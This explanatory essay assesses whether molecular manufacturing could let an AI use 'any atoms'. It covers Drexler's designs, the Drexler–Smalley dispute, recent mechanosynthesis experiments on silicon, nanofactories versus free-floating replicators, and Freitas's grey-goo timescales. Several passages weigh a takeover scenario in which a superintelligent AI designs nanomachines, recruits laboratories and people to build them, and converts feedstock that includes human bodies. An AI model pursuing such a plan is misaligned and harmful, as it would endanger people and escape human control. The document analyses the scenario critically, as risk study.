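Drexler argues that a machine handling a few atoms at a time could produce a kilogram an hour because small machines move more material for their weight. An arm a tenth as long weighs a thousandth as much, so the same material makes a thousand of them. If the tip moves at the same speed, each small arm completes ten times as many strokes a second, and each stroke moves a thousandth of the mass. Together, the thousand small arms move ten times as much material as the large one. By the same scaling, replacing a one-metre arm with an equal weight of arms a tenth of a micrometre long increases throughput ten million times.

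Friction increases by the same factor, but it falls quickly as the arms slow down. In Drexler's figures, 100 kilograms of tiny arms working at full speed would lose 100 megawatts to friction. At a thousandth of that speed they would lose 100 watts and still handle ten tonnes a second. He notes that these figures cover only the arms, not the supply lines, cooling, power and control that a working factory would need, which helps to explain why the example system is so much slower.

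Its energy use depends on what it eats. The version in Omohundro's Stanford talk ran on acetone and air. For a product of pure diamond, the overall reaction would be

$$\mathrm{C_3H_6O + O_2 \longrightarrow 3\,C + 3\,H_2O}$$

Making a kilogram of diamond would take about 1.6 kilograms of acetone and 0.9 kilograms of oxygen, and would leave 1.5 kilograms of water. The reaction releases about 17 megajoules, so a system making a kilogram an hour would give off 4.7 kilowatts, as heat or as power it could use or export. *Nanosystems* therefore treats energy as one of the system's outputs, but most of that energy comes from the acetone, which is a fuel.

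Nobody has built the example system or any complete part of it, so its mass, output, speed and error rate are all calculations. The energy released by the reaction follows from long-established measurements, and the stiffness of diamond is equally well known. The speed and error rate of the complete reaction cycle are much less certain, because they assume tools that nobody has made. The National Research Council's committee accepted that theorists could calculate the error rates, speeds and efficiencies of such systems, but concluded that nobody could yet predict them with confidence. Laboratories have since carried out individual steps, and Future Timeline (2026) describes a team that used molecular tools to bond carbon fragments to chosen sites on silicon. The estimate of a kilogram an hour also assumes that an enormous number of machines can run side by side without interfering with each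 other, which no experiment has come close to testing.

### What goes in

The machines proposed for molecular manufacturing are designed to take in only specific molecules. People who cite the technology to argue that an AI could use any atoms usually overlook this. The sorting devices at the entrance have pockets that each fit a particular molecule, pick it up from the solution, carry it through the wall and release it inside. Some wrong molecules would get through, so Drexler puts several sorters in a row. If each let through one contaminant in a thousand, five in a row would let through one in 10<sup>15</sup>. This works for a few expected impurities in a fairly clean liquid, but it would not work for soil, which contains thousands of different substances, most of them undissolved.

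The tools are just as specialised. A tool that carries a particular carbon fragment can't pick up a silicon atom or a piece of protein. According to the notes of Drexler's 2015 conversation with Open Philanthropy, efficient machinery would have to be specialised for each input, although a large factory could contain many kinds. He described the inputs as simple molecules made from hydrogen, carbon, nitrogen, oxygen, silicon and their neighbours in the periodic table. Other elements could be useful, but they too would have to arrive as simple molecules.

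Drexler has good reasons for concentrating on these elements. Carbon and silicon atoms form strong bonds in fixed directions, so an atom tends to stay where the tool puts it. Metal atoms are easier to move, and scientists have arranged them one by one on smooth metal surfaces. But the resulting structures hold together only at very low temperatures, according to the National Research Council's review. Carbon also makes some of the stiffest materials known, and the machines need that stiffness.

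The choice of elements does little to narrow the range of products. Drexler estimated that a single cubic nanometre could hold any one of more than 10<sup>148</sup> different diamondoid structures. Some products still could not be made. Liquids and gels have no fixed structure to build atom by atom, and he thought some solids would probably be stable once finished but fall apart at every possible stage of construction.

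For people without an industrial supply chain, Drexler suggested a separate chemical processor that would extract useful elements from local materials and dissolve them in water for the factory. He guessed that this would take perhaps five or ten times the minimum energy thermodynamics allows. Using arbitrary matter as feedstock would require such a processor, but the designs in *Nanosystems* don't include one. In his 1981 paper, Drexler imagined molecular devices that would take a frozen cell apart layer by layer, but they were meant to record its structure, a much smaller job than supplying a factory.

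For an AI that had these machines, the value of a lump of matter would depend on how easily it could become feedstock. Natural gas and oil would be among the easiest to convert. Wood, crops and human bodies also contain plenty of carbon, and burning them would break them down into carbon dioxide, water and ash without any nanotechnology. But turning that carbon dioxide into diamond would take at least 33 megajoules per kilogram of diamond, whereas making diamond from acetone would release 17. An adult body contains about 16 kilograms of carbon, as much as 21 kilograms of natural gas. Granite, which has almost no carbon, would be much less valuable.

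## The dispute over whether molecular assemblers are possible

Drexler's designs depend on tools that carry a reactive fragment to one spot, attach it there and let go. Richard Smalley, a chemist at Rice University who shared the 1996 Nobel Prize for discovering fullerenes (hollow cages of carbon atoms), argued in *Scientific American* in September 2001 that no machine could do this. Drexler answered with an open letter, which *Chemical & Engineering News* printed in December 2003 along with three further letters between them. Baum (2003) introduced the exchange in *Drexler and Smalley make the case for and against 'molecular assemblers'* and noted that Smalley also thought talk of dangerous nanomachines threatened public support for nanotechnology.

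### Fat fingers and sticky fingers

Smalley argued in 2001 that a machine would have to control every atom taking part in a reaction to get the intended product. Typically five to fifteen atoms near the reaction site move together, in a space about a nanometre across, and controlling them all would take a separate manipulator for each. The manipulators are made of atoms too, so they can't all fit. He called this the "fat fingers" problem. The "sticky fingers" problem is that a manipulator has to bond to an atom to hold it, and the bond may not break when the machine needs to release the atom.

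Drexler replied that he had never proposed such fingers. His machines would hold reactive molecules, whose atoms stay bonded to their neighbours without anything else gripping them. Smalley welcomed this as agreement that fingers could not place single atoms, but argued that controlling a molecule would take even more fingers, because several of its atoms might move out of place during a reaction.

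Smalley's extension of the argument is weak. Chemists mixing reagents in a flask don't control the individual atoms, yet a well-chosen reaction still gives mostly one product. Smalley gave no reason why holding the reactants in position should make the result worse. He had some excuse for attacking the idea of assemblers with fingers, since *Engines of Creation* had encouraged readers to imagine machines building things atom by atom. Drexler later called that description a technically inaccurate popularisation.

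Drexler's letters deal less well with stickiness. *Nanosystems* had calculated how much more strongly a fragment must bind to the product than to the tool, but in the letters he mostly said that if a reaction gave the wrong product, designers should change the conditions or choose another target. He did supply a diagram of one way for the tool to release a fragment, though nobody had tried it. The tool pushes a carbon fragment into a strained double bond, turns 90 degrees to break half of the double bond that holds the fragment, and pulls to break the rest.

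In his last letter Smalley made a better objection. He granted that pushing two molecules together would cause a reaction, "but most of the time it won't be the reaction you want". The atoms have to follow a particular path, and they can move in far more ways than an arm can control. He had seen no convincing argument that mechanosynthesis could reliably do more than "a very, very short list" of reactions. Drexler had claimed a long list, covering the products of organic chemistry as well as metals, semiconductors, diamond and nanotubes. Neither had experimental evidence of how long the list was.

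### Does precise chemistry need water?

Drexler had compared his machines to enzymes and ribosomes, which also do precise chemistry without fingers. Smalley accepted that a machine with enzyme-like tools could do precise chemistry, but objected that enzymes work only in water and can't build anything that water would destroy. Living things don't make silicon crystals, steel, copper, aluminium or titanium, so he could not see how such a machine would make a radio or a laser. He also asked what would replace water, which helps hold an enzyme in shape and steer other molecules into place.

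Drexler answered that his nanofactories, the desktop systems described in *Nanosystems*, would contain no enzymes. He said conveyors and positioning arms would move molecules into place, instead of solvent and random motion, and chemical groups fixed beside the reaction site could reproduce the effects of solvents and catalysts. Smalley insisted that the tool would still need to be something very much like an enzyme, and that any such system would need a liquid.

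Smalley was wrong that enzymes work only in water. Chemists have known since the 1980s that many of them work in organic solvents with hardly any water. The National Research Council's review notes that the protein complex that makes oxygen in photosynthesis operates in a boundary region with an extremely strong electric field, rather than in a watery environment. Industry makes silicon and steel in furnaces, so chemistry isn't limited to what living things can do. But a furnace doesn't place individual molecular fragments at chosen sites. Drexler claimed that a machine could do so a million times a second, as reliably as a computer switches, given "suitably chosen reactants". He named none that anyone had tested. Smalley took the lack of a working strategy as a sign that Drexler secretly agreed with him, which doesn't follow.

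### Doubts from the laboratory

Researchers who moved molecules in the laboratory had more practical concerns. In 2004 Philip Moriarty, a physicist at the University of Nottingham whose group pushed fullerenes across silicon surfaces, asked how one tool would locate another, as some of the proposed reaction sequences required. He also reported losing count of the experiments that failed because a molecule stuck permanently to the microscope tip. Sticking was therefore a common problem in practice, whether or not the laws of nature made it unavoidable.

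Calculations showed the same trouble. Robert Freitas, Ralph Merkle and colleagues worked on a tool that would hold a pair of carbon atoms with two germanium atoms and leave the pair on diamond. In their simulations, the carbon came away with the tool in four attempts out of five, and every time when silicon replaced the germanium. In their later, more elaborate simulations, the germanium tool succeeded every time, so the result depended on the method of calculation.

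Moriarty agreed to try experiments despite his doubts. His group started in 2008, spent ten months on diamond and got only a few blurred images. Diamond is so hard that touching it spoils the microscope's tip, and the researchers had to move the tip to a metal sample to repair it. They switched to silicon and flipped pairs of surface atoms between two positions using mechanical force alone.

Richard Jones, a physicist then at the University of Sheffield, doubted Drexler's preferred route from soft biological machines to stiff ones. Jones attributed the limited progress to the difficulty of the science, while Drexler attributed it to a lack of agreement on whether the goal was feasible and how to reach it.

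### Reviews without a verdict

In Britain the Royal Society was dismissive, saying it had seen no evidence for such machines in the peer-reviewed literature. Its brief discussion cited little beyond the Drexler–Smalley letters, one paper that Drexler co-wrote and the opinion of one Harvard chemist.

A National Research Council committee held a workshop in February 2005 and devoted about four pages of its 2006 report to whether molecular assemblers are possible. It found that the arguments for molecular manufacturing used accepted scientific knowledge, and it identified no specific error in Drexler's calculations. But it said that to make large objects, the machines would need very low error rates, very high speed and near-perfect energy efficiency, and that nobody could yet predict how close they would come to meeting these requirements. The committee recommended funding experiments to test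 the theoretical designs.

This seems the right reading of the evidence available in 2006. A calculation based on sound physics can show that a design breaks no physical law, yet leave out a side reaction that would ruin it. The committee was more definite about lithography, and saw no fundamental barrier to doing it at atomic dimensions. If the smallest features kept halving every five years, factories would reach that scale around the mid-2040s.

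In 2015 the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy revisited the question by interviewing five people, including Drexler, Moriarty and Jones. It reported their opinions but did not examine the technical arguments. The interviewees generally found it plausible that some form of atomically precise manufacturing was possible in principle. None of them treated the Drexler–Smalley letters as conclusive, and Open Philanthropy knew of no generally accepted proof or refutation. Drexler and Chris Phoenix, another advocate, thought that a form powerful enough to change society might take a decade, given plenty of money and agreement on the route. The others expected it to take longer. The interviewees also thought that dangerous progress would be very unlikely to surprise anyone watching the field closely, unless it came from a secret crash programme.

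### Carbon on silicon

The few researchers working on diamond mechanosynthesis stopped publishing papers after 2011 and filed patents instead. Several of them, including Freitas and Merkle, worked with CBN Nano Technologies, a company in Ottawa funded by the Canadian Bank Note Company and the Canadian government. The company began to publish results in August 2025. *Molecular Tools for Non-Planar Surface Chemistry* (Huff, Blue and colleagues, 2025) describes a small molecule built around a germanium atom with four arms. Three arms bind to a silicon surface and the fourth sticks up, ready to give or take a fragment.

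The next step was a new way of using a scanning tunnelling microscope. Normally this instrument moves a sharp metal tip over a surface and measures the tiny current that crosses the gap. The current changes steeply with distance, so the microscope can map the surface atom by atom. Controlled chemistry is difficult with such a tip because nobody knows exactly which atoms are at its end, and they can change whenever it touches something. Barrera, Thanabalasingam and colleagues (2025), in *Inverted-Mode Scanning Tunneling Microscopy for Atomically Precise Fabrication*, reversed the arrangement by moving a silicon chip with a flat, clean end over a surface scattered with tall molecules. Each molecule produced an image of the end of the chip. The molecules also serve as the tools for building on the chip. After a reaction, the researchers can move the chip to a fresh molecule and inspect the same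 site.

Their tool molecule has a rigid cage of the same shape as the smallest unit of diamond, with a germanium atom at one corner. Three legs attach it to the surface, and a pair of carbon atoms sticks up from the germanium with an iodine atom as a cap. An operation goes like this:

1. The researchers take an image to find a molecule that is standing upright, and choose a site on the chip.
2. Away from that site, they raise the voltage until the iodine comes off, which leaves the carbon pair highly reactive.
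3. They line the molecule up with the site and set the voltage to zero, so that no current flows.
4. They bring the two surfaces together, pull them apart and take another image. If nothing has changed, they go 0.05 nanometres deeper and try again.
5. Once the image changes, they use a fresh molecule to see what happened at the site.

In the 2025 experiments, the carbon pair pulled single hydrogen atoms off the chip. In *Atomically precise mechanosynthesis of carbon structures on hydrogenated Si(100) by inverted-mode STM*, Cowie, Deimert and colleagues (2026) deposited the carbon pair itself. They removed two hydrogen atoms from neighbouring rows of the chip's surface, and the carbon pair bridged the gap between the exposed silicon atoms. They placed nine pairs in an X and added pairs to others already in place, forming new carbon–carbon bonds and four-carbon chains. In *Towards Atom-by-Atom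 Fabrication*, Blue, Morin and colleagues (2026) used the same tool on bare silicon, then designed another to remove silicon atoms.

| Operation | Temperature | Successes | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remove a hydrogen atom | 4.4 K | 27 of 28, but only 20 took the chosen atom | Barrera and colleagues |
| Remove another hydrogen atom across the gap | 4.4 K | 24 of 24, of which 21 gave the intended pair of sites | Barrera and colleagues |
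| Place a carbon pair at a prepared site | 4 K | 184 of 197 | Cowie and colleagues |
| Place another pair beside it | 4 K | 71 of 73 | Cowie and colleagues |
| Lengthen one pair into a four-carbon chain | 4 K | 45 of 49 | Cowie and colleagues |
| Lengthen the neighbouring pair too | 4 K | 27 of 32 | Cowie and colleagues |
| Leave a carbon pair on bare silicon | 4 K | 107 of 197 | Blue and colleagues |
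| Remove a silicon atom with the redesigned tool | 4 K | 63 of 63 | Blue and colleagues |
| Remove a silicon atom with the redesigned tool | 77 K | 100 of 100 | Blue and colleagues |

Four kelvin is −269 °C, and 77 kelvin is −196 °C, the temperature of liquid nitrogen. The researchers identified the products by comparing images with simulated ones and by watching how a tool's images changed after it lost or gained atoms. An experiment using a different method provides some support. In *Electron-Induced Formation of C2 on Si(100) from Acetylene and Ethylene* (2026), Oliver MacLean and colleagues at the company used electrons to strip hydrogen from gas molecules on silicon and got the same carbon pairs, but the pairs formed wherever the gas landed.

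The most surprising result is how reliably the tool releases its carbon. Cowie and colleagues calculate that the bond between carbon and germanium is slightly stronger than the bond between carbon and silicon, at 5.20 against 5.14 electronvolts. On those numbers alone, the carbon should stay on the tool slightly more often than not. Drexler's rule for a nearly perfect tool requires the energy difference to favor transfer by about 86 kilojoules per mole, but here it favors staying on the tool by about 6. On a prepared site the carbon nevertheless went to the silicon more than nine times in ten. The simulations suggest that once the carbon has left the germanium, its free end swings over and bonds to the other exposed silicon atom, which would make the transfer hard to reverse.

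On bare silicon, the same tool often tore out a silicon atom instead of leaving its carbon. Smalley was therefore right that pushing molecules together often causes the wrong reaction, but changing the site or the tool can fix it, as Drexler argued. Blue and colleagues replaced the tool's germanium atom with carbon, which holds the carbon pair more strongly, and shortened its legs to favour removing silicon. The new tool never left its carbon behind in 163 attempts.

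### Which objections survive

These experiments refute Smalley's objections of principle. A molecule with a single reactive end did the work without extra fingers, in a vacuum rather than a liquid, and released what it was carrying. *Mechanosynthesis*, a 2026 essay by advocates of cryonics, who hope that molecular machines will one day repair frozen bodies, concludes that fat and sticky fingers were design problems, not fundamental prohibitions. Cryonics advocates have an obvious stake in the answer, but they are right on this point. However, all the positive results come from one company, which holds patents on the method and keeps the underlying data as its intellectual property, so another laboratory ought to repeat them.

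So far, the company's tools can only remove hydrogen or silicon, put a carbon pair on silicon, and add another carbon pair to one already there, all on one type of silicon surface. Nobody has built diamond this way. Conference abstracts suggest that the company is now working on hydrogen-containing fragments, which have two different ends and so have to arrive the right way round.

Errors are also far too common for manufacturing. Multiplying the four success rates for two neighbouring four-carbon chains gives about a 70 per cent chance of finishing without a mistake. At 93 per cent per step, 100 placements in a row would succeed about once in a thousand tries. Even after 163 successes in 163 tries, we can be 95 per cent confident only that the failure rate is below about 2 per cent, whereas Drexler wanted one error in 10<sup>15</sup>. Correcting mistakes would help, and Blue and colleagues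 did this once in a simple form by going back to pick up a stray silicon atom.

The cold makes accuracy easier by reducing thermal vibration. Leaving quantum effects aside, a tool with a stiffness of 0.07 newtons per metre at 4 kelvin is as steady as one with a stiffness of 5 newtons per metre at room temperature. Yet seven of the first 27 hydrogen atoms came from the wrong place, so vibration is probably not the main source of error at present. Cowie and colleagues suspect that the stray hydrogen removals in their own experiments were caused by flexible tools, imprecise positioning, or hydrogen atoms crossing the gap by quantum tunnelling.

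Throughput is another problem. None of the company's papers reports how long an operation takes, but a procedure that needs a new image after every small movement must be slow. An instrument that placed one carbon pair every second would need about 800 million years to lay down a microgram of carbon. At the million operations a second that Drexler expects of each device, this would still take about 800 years, which is why his factory needs an enormous number of devices working side by side. The present tools also work only once. Nobody has reloaded one, so after each operation the researchers have to find another molecule that happened to land the right way up.

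The products are small and almost flat, too. The largest pattern has 18 carbon atoms, in separate pairs, and the longest chain has four. In diamond, each atom bonds to several neighbours and the atoms form rings in three dimensions. No one has made even a small closed framework of that kind by mechanosynthesis. Self-copying is further off still, since a microscope in a vacuum chamber cooled with liquid helium can't make any of its own parts.

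### How much experiment would a superintelligence need?

How long an AI would take to develop this technology would depend partly on how many experiments it needed. A 2023 LessWrong post, *Making Nanobots isn't a one-shot process, even for an artificial superintelligence*, disputes Yudkowsky's scenario, in which an AI designs molecular machines by thought, orders the ingredients from online laboratories and gets someone to mix them. The post grants that an experienced engineer can design a circuit board that works first time, but only because every component is already well understood, and nobody has such components for new molecular machines. It argues that simulation can't supply that understanding, because large systems are too complicated to calculate from the basic laws of physics and shortcuts need checking against measurements. An AI would therefore need good laboratories and the cooperation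 of the people in them, who could delay it by years.

Yudkowsky replied that in 2008 the same style of argument would have made protein folding look impossible for a superintelligence. At the time, he had claimed only that such an AI could handle proteins chosen because they fold predictably. AlphaFold 2, which is far short of superintelligence, later predicted the shapes of natural proteins. This is a fair point about the sceptics' record, but AlphaFold 2 learned from about 170,000 structures that laboratories had measured over five decades, and mechanosynthesis has nothing comparable. The company's three papers on the inverted microscope tabulate 763 operations with two tools. Yudkowsky's AI would start with proteins, so the protein data would help it at first, though less once it moved on to stiffer materials.

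Others in the discussion defended simulation. One pointed out that density functional theory, a standard method for approximating how electrons behave in molecules, is often accurate enough. An AI would need such demanding calculations only for its basic parts, and could then reuse those parts without recalculating their behavior, as circuit designers do with transistors. Another quoted Drexler's argument that engineers routinely cope with incomplete knowledge by leaving safety margins and avoiding designs that depend on what they can't predict.

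The experiments on silicon partly support both sides. For the germanium tool, the calculated strengths of the two competing bonds were so close that the researchers could not predict which would break, and they had to find out by trying it hundreds of times. When they substituted carbon, they correctly predicted which outcome would become more likely. So an AI that used only reactions in which the competing bonds differ widely in strength could probably skip many experiments. But it would need enough of those reactions to build a working machine, which brings back Smalley's question about how long the list of usable reactions is.

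Some of the obstacles would not have shown up in calculations. Only some of the tool molecules gave good images of a hydrogen-coated chip, and Barrera and colleagues don't know why. At first they shaped a flat silicon tip inside the microscope, and it took them between a few hours and a month to get a usable one. They later found that heating a ready-made chip to 1,200 °C for five minutes worked reliably. A cleverer researcher might have started with the chips. But the silicon samples still need several hours at 650 °C to release trapped gas before anyone can use them, and thinking faster doesn't shorten that. An AI could prepare many samples at once if it had the equipment.

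Some of the laboratories Yudkowsky had in mind in 2008 advertised a 72-hour turnaround, which leaves time for two rounds of ordering and testing in the week his sketch allowed. In 2018 the biologist Dan Gibson described a machine that makes DNA and proteins from an emailed file in one or two days. With that machine, an AI might fit in three to seven rounds. Almost every stage would then have to work on the first or second attempt.

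## Desktop nanofactories and free-floating replicators

If an AI managed to build working molecular machines, the raw materials they could use would depend on whether it put them in a nanofactory or made them free-floating replicators. Machines in a nanofactory would receive only prepared chemicals. Free-floating replicators, the subject of warnings about runaway nanotechnology, would be microscopic machines that gather their own materials and copy themselves outdoors. Nanofactories and replicators could both multiply quickly, but only replicators could use unprocessed material, such as the wood in a forest.

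| | Nanofactory | Free-floating replicator |
|---|---|---|
| Raw material | A few simple chemicals in solution | Living matter, air or rock, as it finds them |
| Instructions | From a computer that serves the whole factory | Carried on board |
| Energy | Electricity or a supplied fuel | Sunlight, or the chemical energy of what it consumes |
| Copying | Only while someone supplies all of the above | Unaided |

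A machine can be microscopic without being free-floating. An assembler that Freitas and Merkle describe in *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* takes in acetylene. To copy itself, it also needs 30 atoms each of silicon and tin, or similar elements, for its tool tips, so it would stop if no one supplied these materials.

### Growth without foraging

*Engines of Creation* made free-floating replicators famous. In it, Drexler warned that omnivorous artificial "bacteria" could "reduce the biosphere to dust in a matter of days", a scenario that became known as grey goo. The devices in the *Nanosystems* factory are specialised, and *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* points out that none of them could copy itself, even if the factory as a whole could.

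In *Safe exponential manufacturing* (2004), Drexler and Chris Phoenix, research director of the Center for Responsible Nanotechnology, granted that early proposals relied on small self-replicating machines but argued that productive factories can do without them. In a passage quoted in *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines*, they wrote that such factories need no "ability to move about, use natural resources, or undergo incremental mutation". They added that engineers could use advanced nanotechnology to build free-living replicators, but only "with great difficulty and little incentive". In *You have been 'grey gooed'*, written for a general readership that June, Drexler (2004) called systems that don't copy themselves simpler and more efficient.

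A production system grows exponentially whenever it can add to its own capacity at a rate proportional to its size. In a scheme called exponential assembly, which *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* also covers, robotic arms on two facing surfaces build more arms, going from one to two to four until they run out of room. Lithography supplies their parts, and outside equipment powers the arms and directs their movements, so they don't have to search for parts or power.

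Drexler blamed the grey goo scenario for hampering public debate, so he had a motive to distinguish his factories from it. But the engineering argument for the distinction doesn't depend on his motive, and a detailed factory design shows why.

### From feedstock to product

Phoenix (2003), in *Design of a Primitive Nanofactory*, worked out a factory about a metre wide. Its basic unit is a fabricator, a programmable device that does the mechanosynthesis. Production would go like this:

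1. A solution brings simple molecules, mostly of carbon and hydrogen, to the fabricators, which pick out the ones they need.
2. A central computer sends the product's design to about 16 trillion production modules. Each has its own computer, 8,192 working fabricators and 4,930 spares.
3. Each fabricator spends about three hours building a block 200 nanometres wide, which contains up to 1.4 billion atoms.
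4. The module sets aside faulty blocks and joins the good ones, eight at a time, into blocks twice as wide. Ridges on their faces lock together, so this takes no chemistry.
5. Larger and larger machines repeat the joining. After 19 rounds the result is a cube 10.5 centimetres wide, weighing about 4 kilograms if it is solid diamond, which can unfold into a bigger shape.

Phoenix allowed 140 kilowatt-hours of energy per kilogram of product, or up to 250 with cooling. About a tenth of the 140 is for chemistry, and most of the rest covers friction and computing, with a generous margin. At full speed the factory would give off about 200 kilowatts of heat, roughly as much as a hundred electric heaters. A fluid full of tiny ice capsules would carry the heat away.

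The factory would weigh about 9 kilograms and could make another in about fifteen hours. Building the first factory from a single fabricator would take about 40 days if every intermediate design worked the first time. These figures all depend on the fabricator, which Phoenix assumed and did not design. He called his three-hour cycle "plausible, though not defensible".

The power supply would soon limit copying at that speed. About ten million of these factories would use as much electricity as the world now generates, and one factory could multiply to ten million in about fifteen days. Together they would make about 120 million tonnes of goods a year, compared with the nearly two billion tonnes of steel the world produces. They could build solar collectors, which Phoenix expected to generate as much energy within days as it took to make them, but the collectors would need land and the factories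 would still need feedstock.

### What a replicator would have to carry

The Center for Responsible Nanotechnology, quoted in *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines*, says a free-floating replicator must combine fabrication, control, metabolism, a shell and mobility in one tiny package. A nanofactory's fabricators can only fabricate, and would be inert outside the factory.

Control alone would be a serious problem for a free-floating replicator. Phoenix allowed up to 50 bytes of instructions for each atom, which is practical in a factory because one computer serves thousands of fabricators. The smallest replicator that Freitas thought plausible has about 70 million atoms. At 50 bytes per atom, its instructions would take up 3.5 gigabytes, or 400 bits for every atom in the replicator, and could not fit inside it. The replicator would need a far more compact description, and therefore a simple,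 repetitive body. Bacteria work from very compact descriptions, so this does not prove that such a replicator is impossible.

Metabolism means breaking down whatever the machine lands on and sorting the pieces into feedstock. Wood, leaves, insects and soil would each need different tools. Freitas's 70 million atoms cover two arms and a simple computer, so adding digestive equipment would make the machine bigger and slower to copy.

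The shell has to keep out stray chemicals and ultraviolet light. For an airborne replicator, Freitas calculated a graphite shield 215 nanometres thick around a core with a radius of 59 nanometres. The working machinery would fill only about 1 per cent of the volume, but the replicator would have to build the other 99 per cent, the shield, for every copy.

Replicators carried by the wind at a typical 10 metres a second would then take more than three weeks to get from a single starting point to the far side of the world.

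### Could replicators consume the biosphere?

The most thorough attempt to put numbers on grey goo is by Freitas (2000), in *Some Limits to Global Ecophagy by Biovorous Nanoreplicators, with Public Policy Recommendations*. He started with doubling alone. If a population grows from mass *M*<sub>0</sub> to *M*, and τ is the time a machine takes to build its own mass, the growth takes

$$t = \tau \ln\frac{M}{M_0}$$

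One 70-million-atom machine weighs 1.7 × 10<sup>-18</sup> kilograms. Living things contain about 1.1 × 10<sup>15</sup> kilograms of carbon, 23 per cent of their mass, and this supply limits how many carbon-based replicators could be made from them. With τ at 100 seconds, converting all of it would take about 7,600 seconds, or roughly two hours. Freitas then asked what would slow it down.

One limit on replicators is the supply of scarce elements. The published designs he examined contain 4 to 8 per cent sulphur by weight, but the human body, his stand-in for living matter, contains only 0.2 per cent. A replicator short of sulphur might therefore take up to 41 times as long to copy itself. The sulphur in living things would also be enough for only a tenth to a quarter of the replicators that the carbon would allow, so the rest of the sulphur would have to come from soil or the sea. But this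 limit is weak, because the design percentages come from three small parts (a motion controller, a pump and a gear), and a designer who expected the shortage would look for parts that need less sulphur.

Energy is a harder limit to overcome. Freitas used Drexler's estimate that machines not designed to save energy would give off about 100 megajoules for each kilogram they build. A kilogram of replicator would use the carbon from more than 4 kilograms of living matter, which would release about 80 megajoules if burned like wood. Burning it would turn the carbon into carbon dioxide, so the replicators could not use the same carbon as both fuel and building material. Freitas doubted that chemical energy alone could complete the conversion. Sunlight could supply the rest, since a patch of land receives roughly as much energy in ten clear days as replicators could recover from everything living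 on it.

He dismissed ordinary rock because it supplies too little energy. Its natural radioactivity provides less than a millionth of a watt per cubic metre, and designs for molecular machines need at least 100,000 watts. Replicators made from rock could live on the surface and use sunlight, but even if they covered all the world's land, they would take about 2.6 years to convert the top centimetre and, at that rate, more than two centuries to convert a metre of granite.

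### Waste heat sets the pace

The limit that Freitas stressed most is heat. The Earth can lose extra heat only by getting warmer, so a given rise in temperature allows a given amount of waste power:

$$P_{\text{waste}} = 4\pi R^2\varepsilon\sigma T^4 - P_{\text{sun}}$$

Here *R* is the Earth's radius, ε is how well its surface radiates, σ is the Stefan–Boltzmann constant and *P*<sub>sun</sub> is the power that arrives as sunlight. A rise of 4 °C allows about 10<sup>16</sup> watts, about 500 times what humanity uses. Freitas concluded that replicators that stayed within that limit would need about 20 months. If they warmed the planet by 19 °C, they would reach the heat limit after converting 0.001 per cent of living matter, and the last 17 doublings would take about seven months.

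By Freitas's own figures, these times are too long. They imply that the last doubling alone releases 5 × 10<sup>23</sup> joules, five times as much as he says the entire biosphere would release if it burned. The mistake seems to be that he charged 100 megajoules to every kilogram of living matter, although Drexler's figure is for each kilogram of finished product, and the product can't exceed 23 per cent of the total. Charging it only to the replicators gives about 1.2 × 10<sup>23</sup> joules for the whole conversion, and much shorter times:

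| Waste heat per kilogram built | Basis | Time if the Earth warms by 4 °C | Time if it warms by 19 °C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 MJ | Phoenix's nanofactory, before cooling | 22 months | 4 months |
| 100 MJ | Freitas's assumption | 4 months | 4 weeks |
| 10 MJ | Somewhat better than plants | 2 weeks | 3 days |
| 0.1 MJ | Drexler's theoretical minimum | 3 hours | Copying speed sets the limit, at about 2 hours |

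The times depend almost entirely on the energy needed to build a kilogram of replicators, which nobody has measured. The programmer Hal Finney (2000), in *Freitas on Gray Goo*, complained that Freitas's figure of 100 megajoules made the replicators less efficient than plants, which take in about 38 megajoules for each kilogram of carbon they fix. He noted that at 10 megajoules, Freitas's seven months would shrink to about three weeks. He also found the 20 months absurd. Freitas had chosen the 4 °C warming limit because climate monitoring would notice it at once, but nothing about the machines would stop them there. Yudkowsky wrote the next day that Finney was right about everything except a complaint about the paper's title.

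Finney was right that 100 megajoules isn't a minimum. But three years later, Phoenix allowed five times that amount in a factory design, even though a factory doesn't have to do a replicator's extra work. Ten megajoules looks optimistic for an early machine that has to break down whatever it touches.

Peter McCluskey questioned whether heat would have to slow the replicators down. Freitas had calculated that if the heat spread evenly, the oceans and land could absorb it and warm by about a hundredth of a degree. Replicators sitting on leaves couldn't spread it, because still air conducts heat very badly. A factory could pipe its heat to the sea, so the heat limit applies mainly to free-floating replicators.

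### Air, sunlight and the 2025 criticism

Freitas also considered replicators that would float in the air, run on sunlight and build themselves from the carbon, hydrogen, oxygen and nitrogen around them. He calculated that, ignoring travel time, the descendants of one such machine could block the sun in about two days. Finney doubted that anyone could build a replicator from those four elements alone, since most larger designs also use others. In Freitas's comparison, those four elements make up 91 per cent of the motion controller but only 30 per cent of the gear.

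This case reappears in *Nanotechnology and Protein Synthesis*, part of the online supplement to Yudkowsky and Soares's 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They object that Freitas presented his numbers as a limit on how fast replicators could spread, even though the numbers combine assumptions that err in opposite directions. He assumed a heavy radiation shield because *Nanosystems* had assumed that a single radiation strike would disable a machine. Drexler made that cautious assumption so that readers could trust any design that worked under it, but it makes the replicators too slow in a calculation of their greatest possible speed. Yudkowsky and Soares conclude that Freitas's result is neither an upper nor a lower bound, and that consuming the biosphere from a single replicator might take anywhere from three hours to thirty days.

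They are right that Freitas mixed the two kinds of assumption, but their example has less effect than they suggest. The shield matters only for the airborne machines. His figures for living matter on the ground don't include one, because heat limits the speed there. For the airborne case, he did consider a sturdier machine that could survive a hundred broken bonds, and it still needed a shield 115 nanometres thick. Removing the shield would cut his two-day estimate to about eleven hours.

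Thirty days is possible on the corrected heat figures, even at 100 megajoules per kilogram, if the planet warms by about 16 °C. Three hours is not possible, because it would require waste heat close to Drexler's theoretical minimum, and Freitas knew of no design that could come near that. Replicators starting from one place would also have to cross half the world at more than five times the speed of sound, so something like a rocket would have to carry them.

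The supplement also departs from its sources on what the machines would use. It says systems like those in *Nanosystems* copy themselves from sunlight and air, but Drexler's example system takes in a solution of organic molecules. It adds that Freitas's airborne machines would darken the sky in under three days "while also consuming the entire biosphere". In his calculation, they take carbon dioxide from the air, and would have used less than a thousandth of the carbon there when the sky went dark. With no additional sunlight to draw on, they would need another 72 days to use up the rest. Most plants would die in the dark, but the replicators would not have consumed them.

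### Which design the claim needs

The claim that an AI could use any atoms assumes equipment that can process matter as it is found. Of the two designs, only the free-floating replicator would do this, and even in theory it would be limited to living matter, air, and rock, which it would consume at less than half a centimetre a year. Nobody has designed such a replicator in detail. GiveWell's *Risks from atomically precise manufacturing* calls it highly uncertain whether anyone could, and adds that such machines would have to be deliberately designed.

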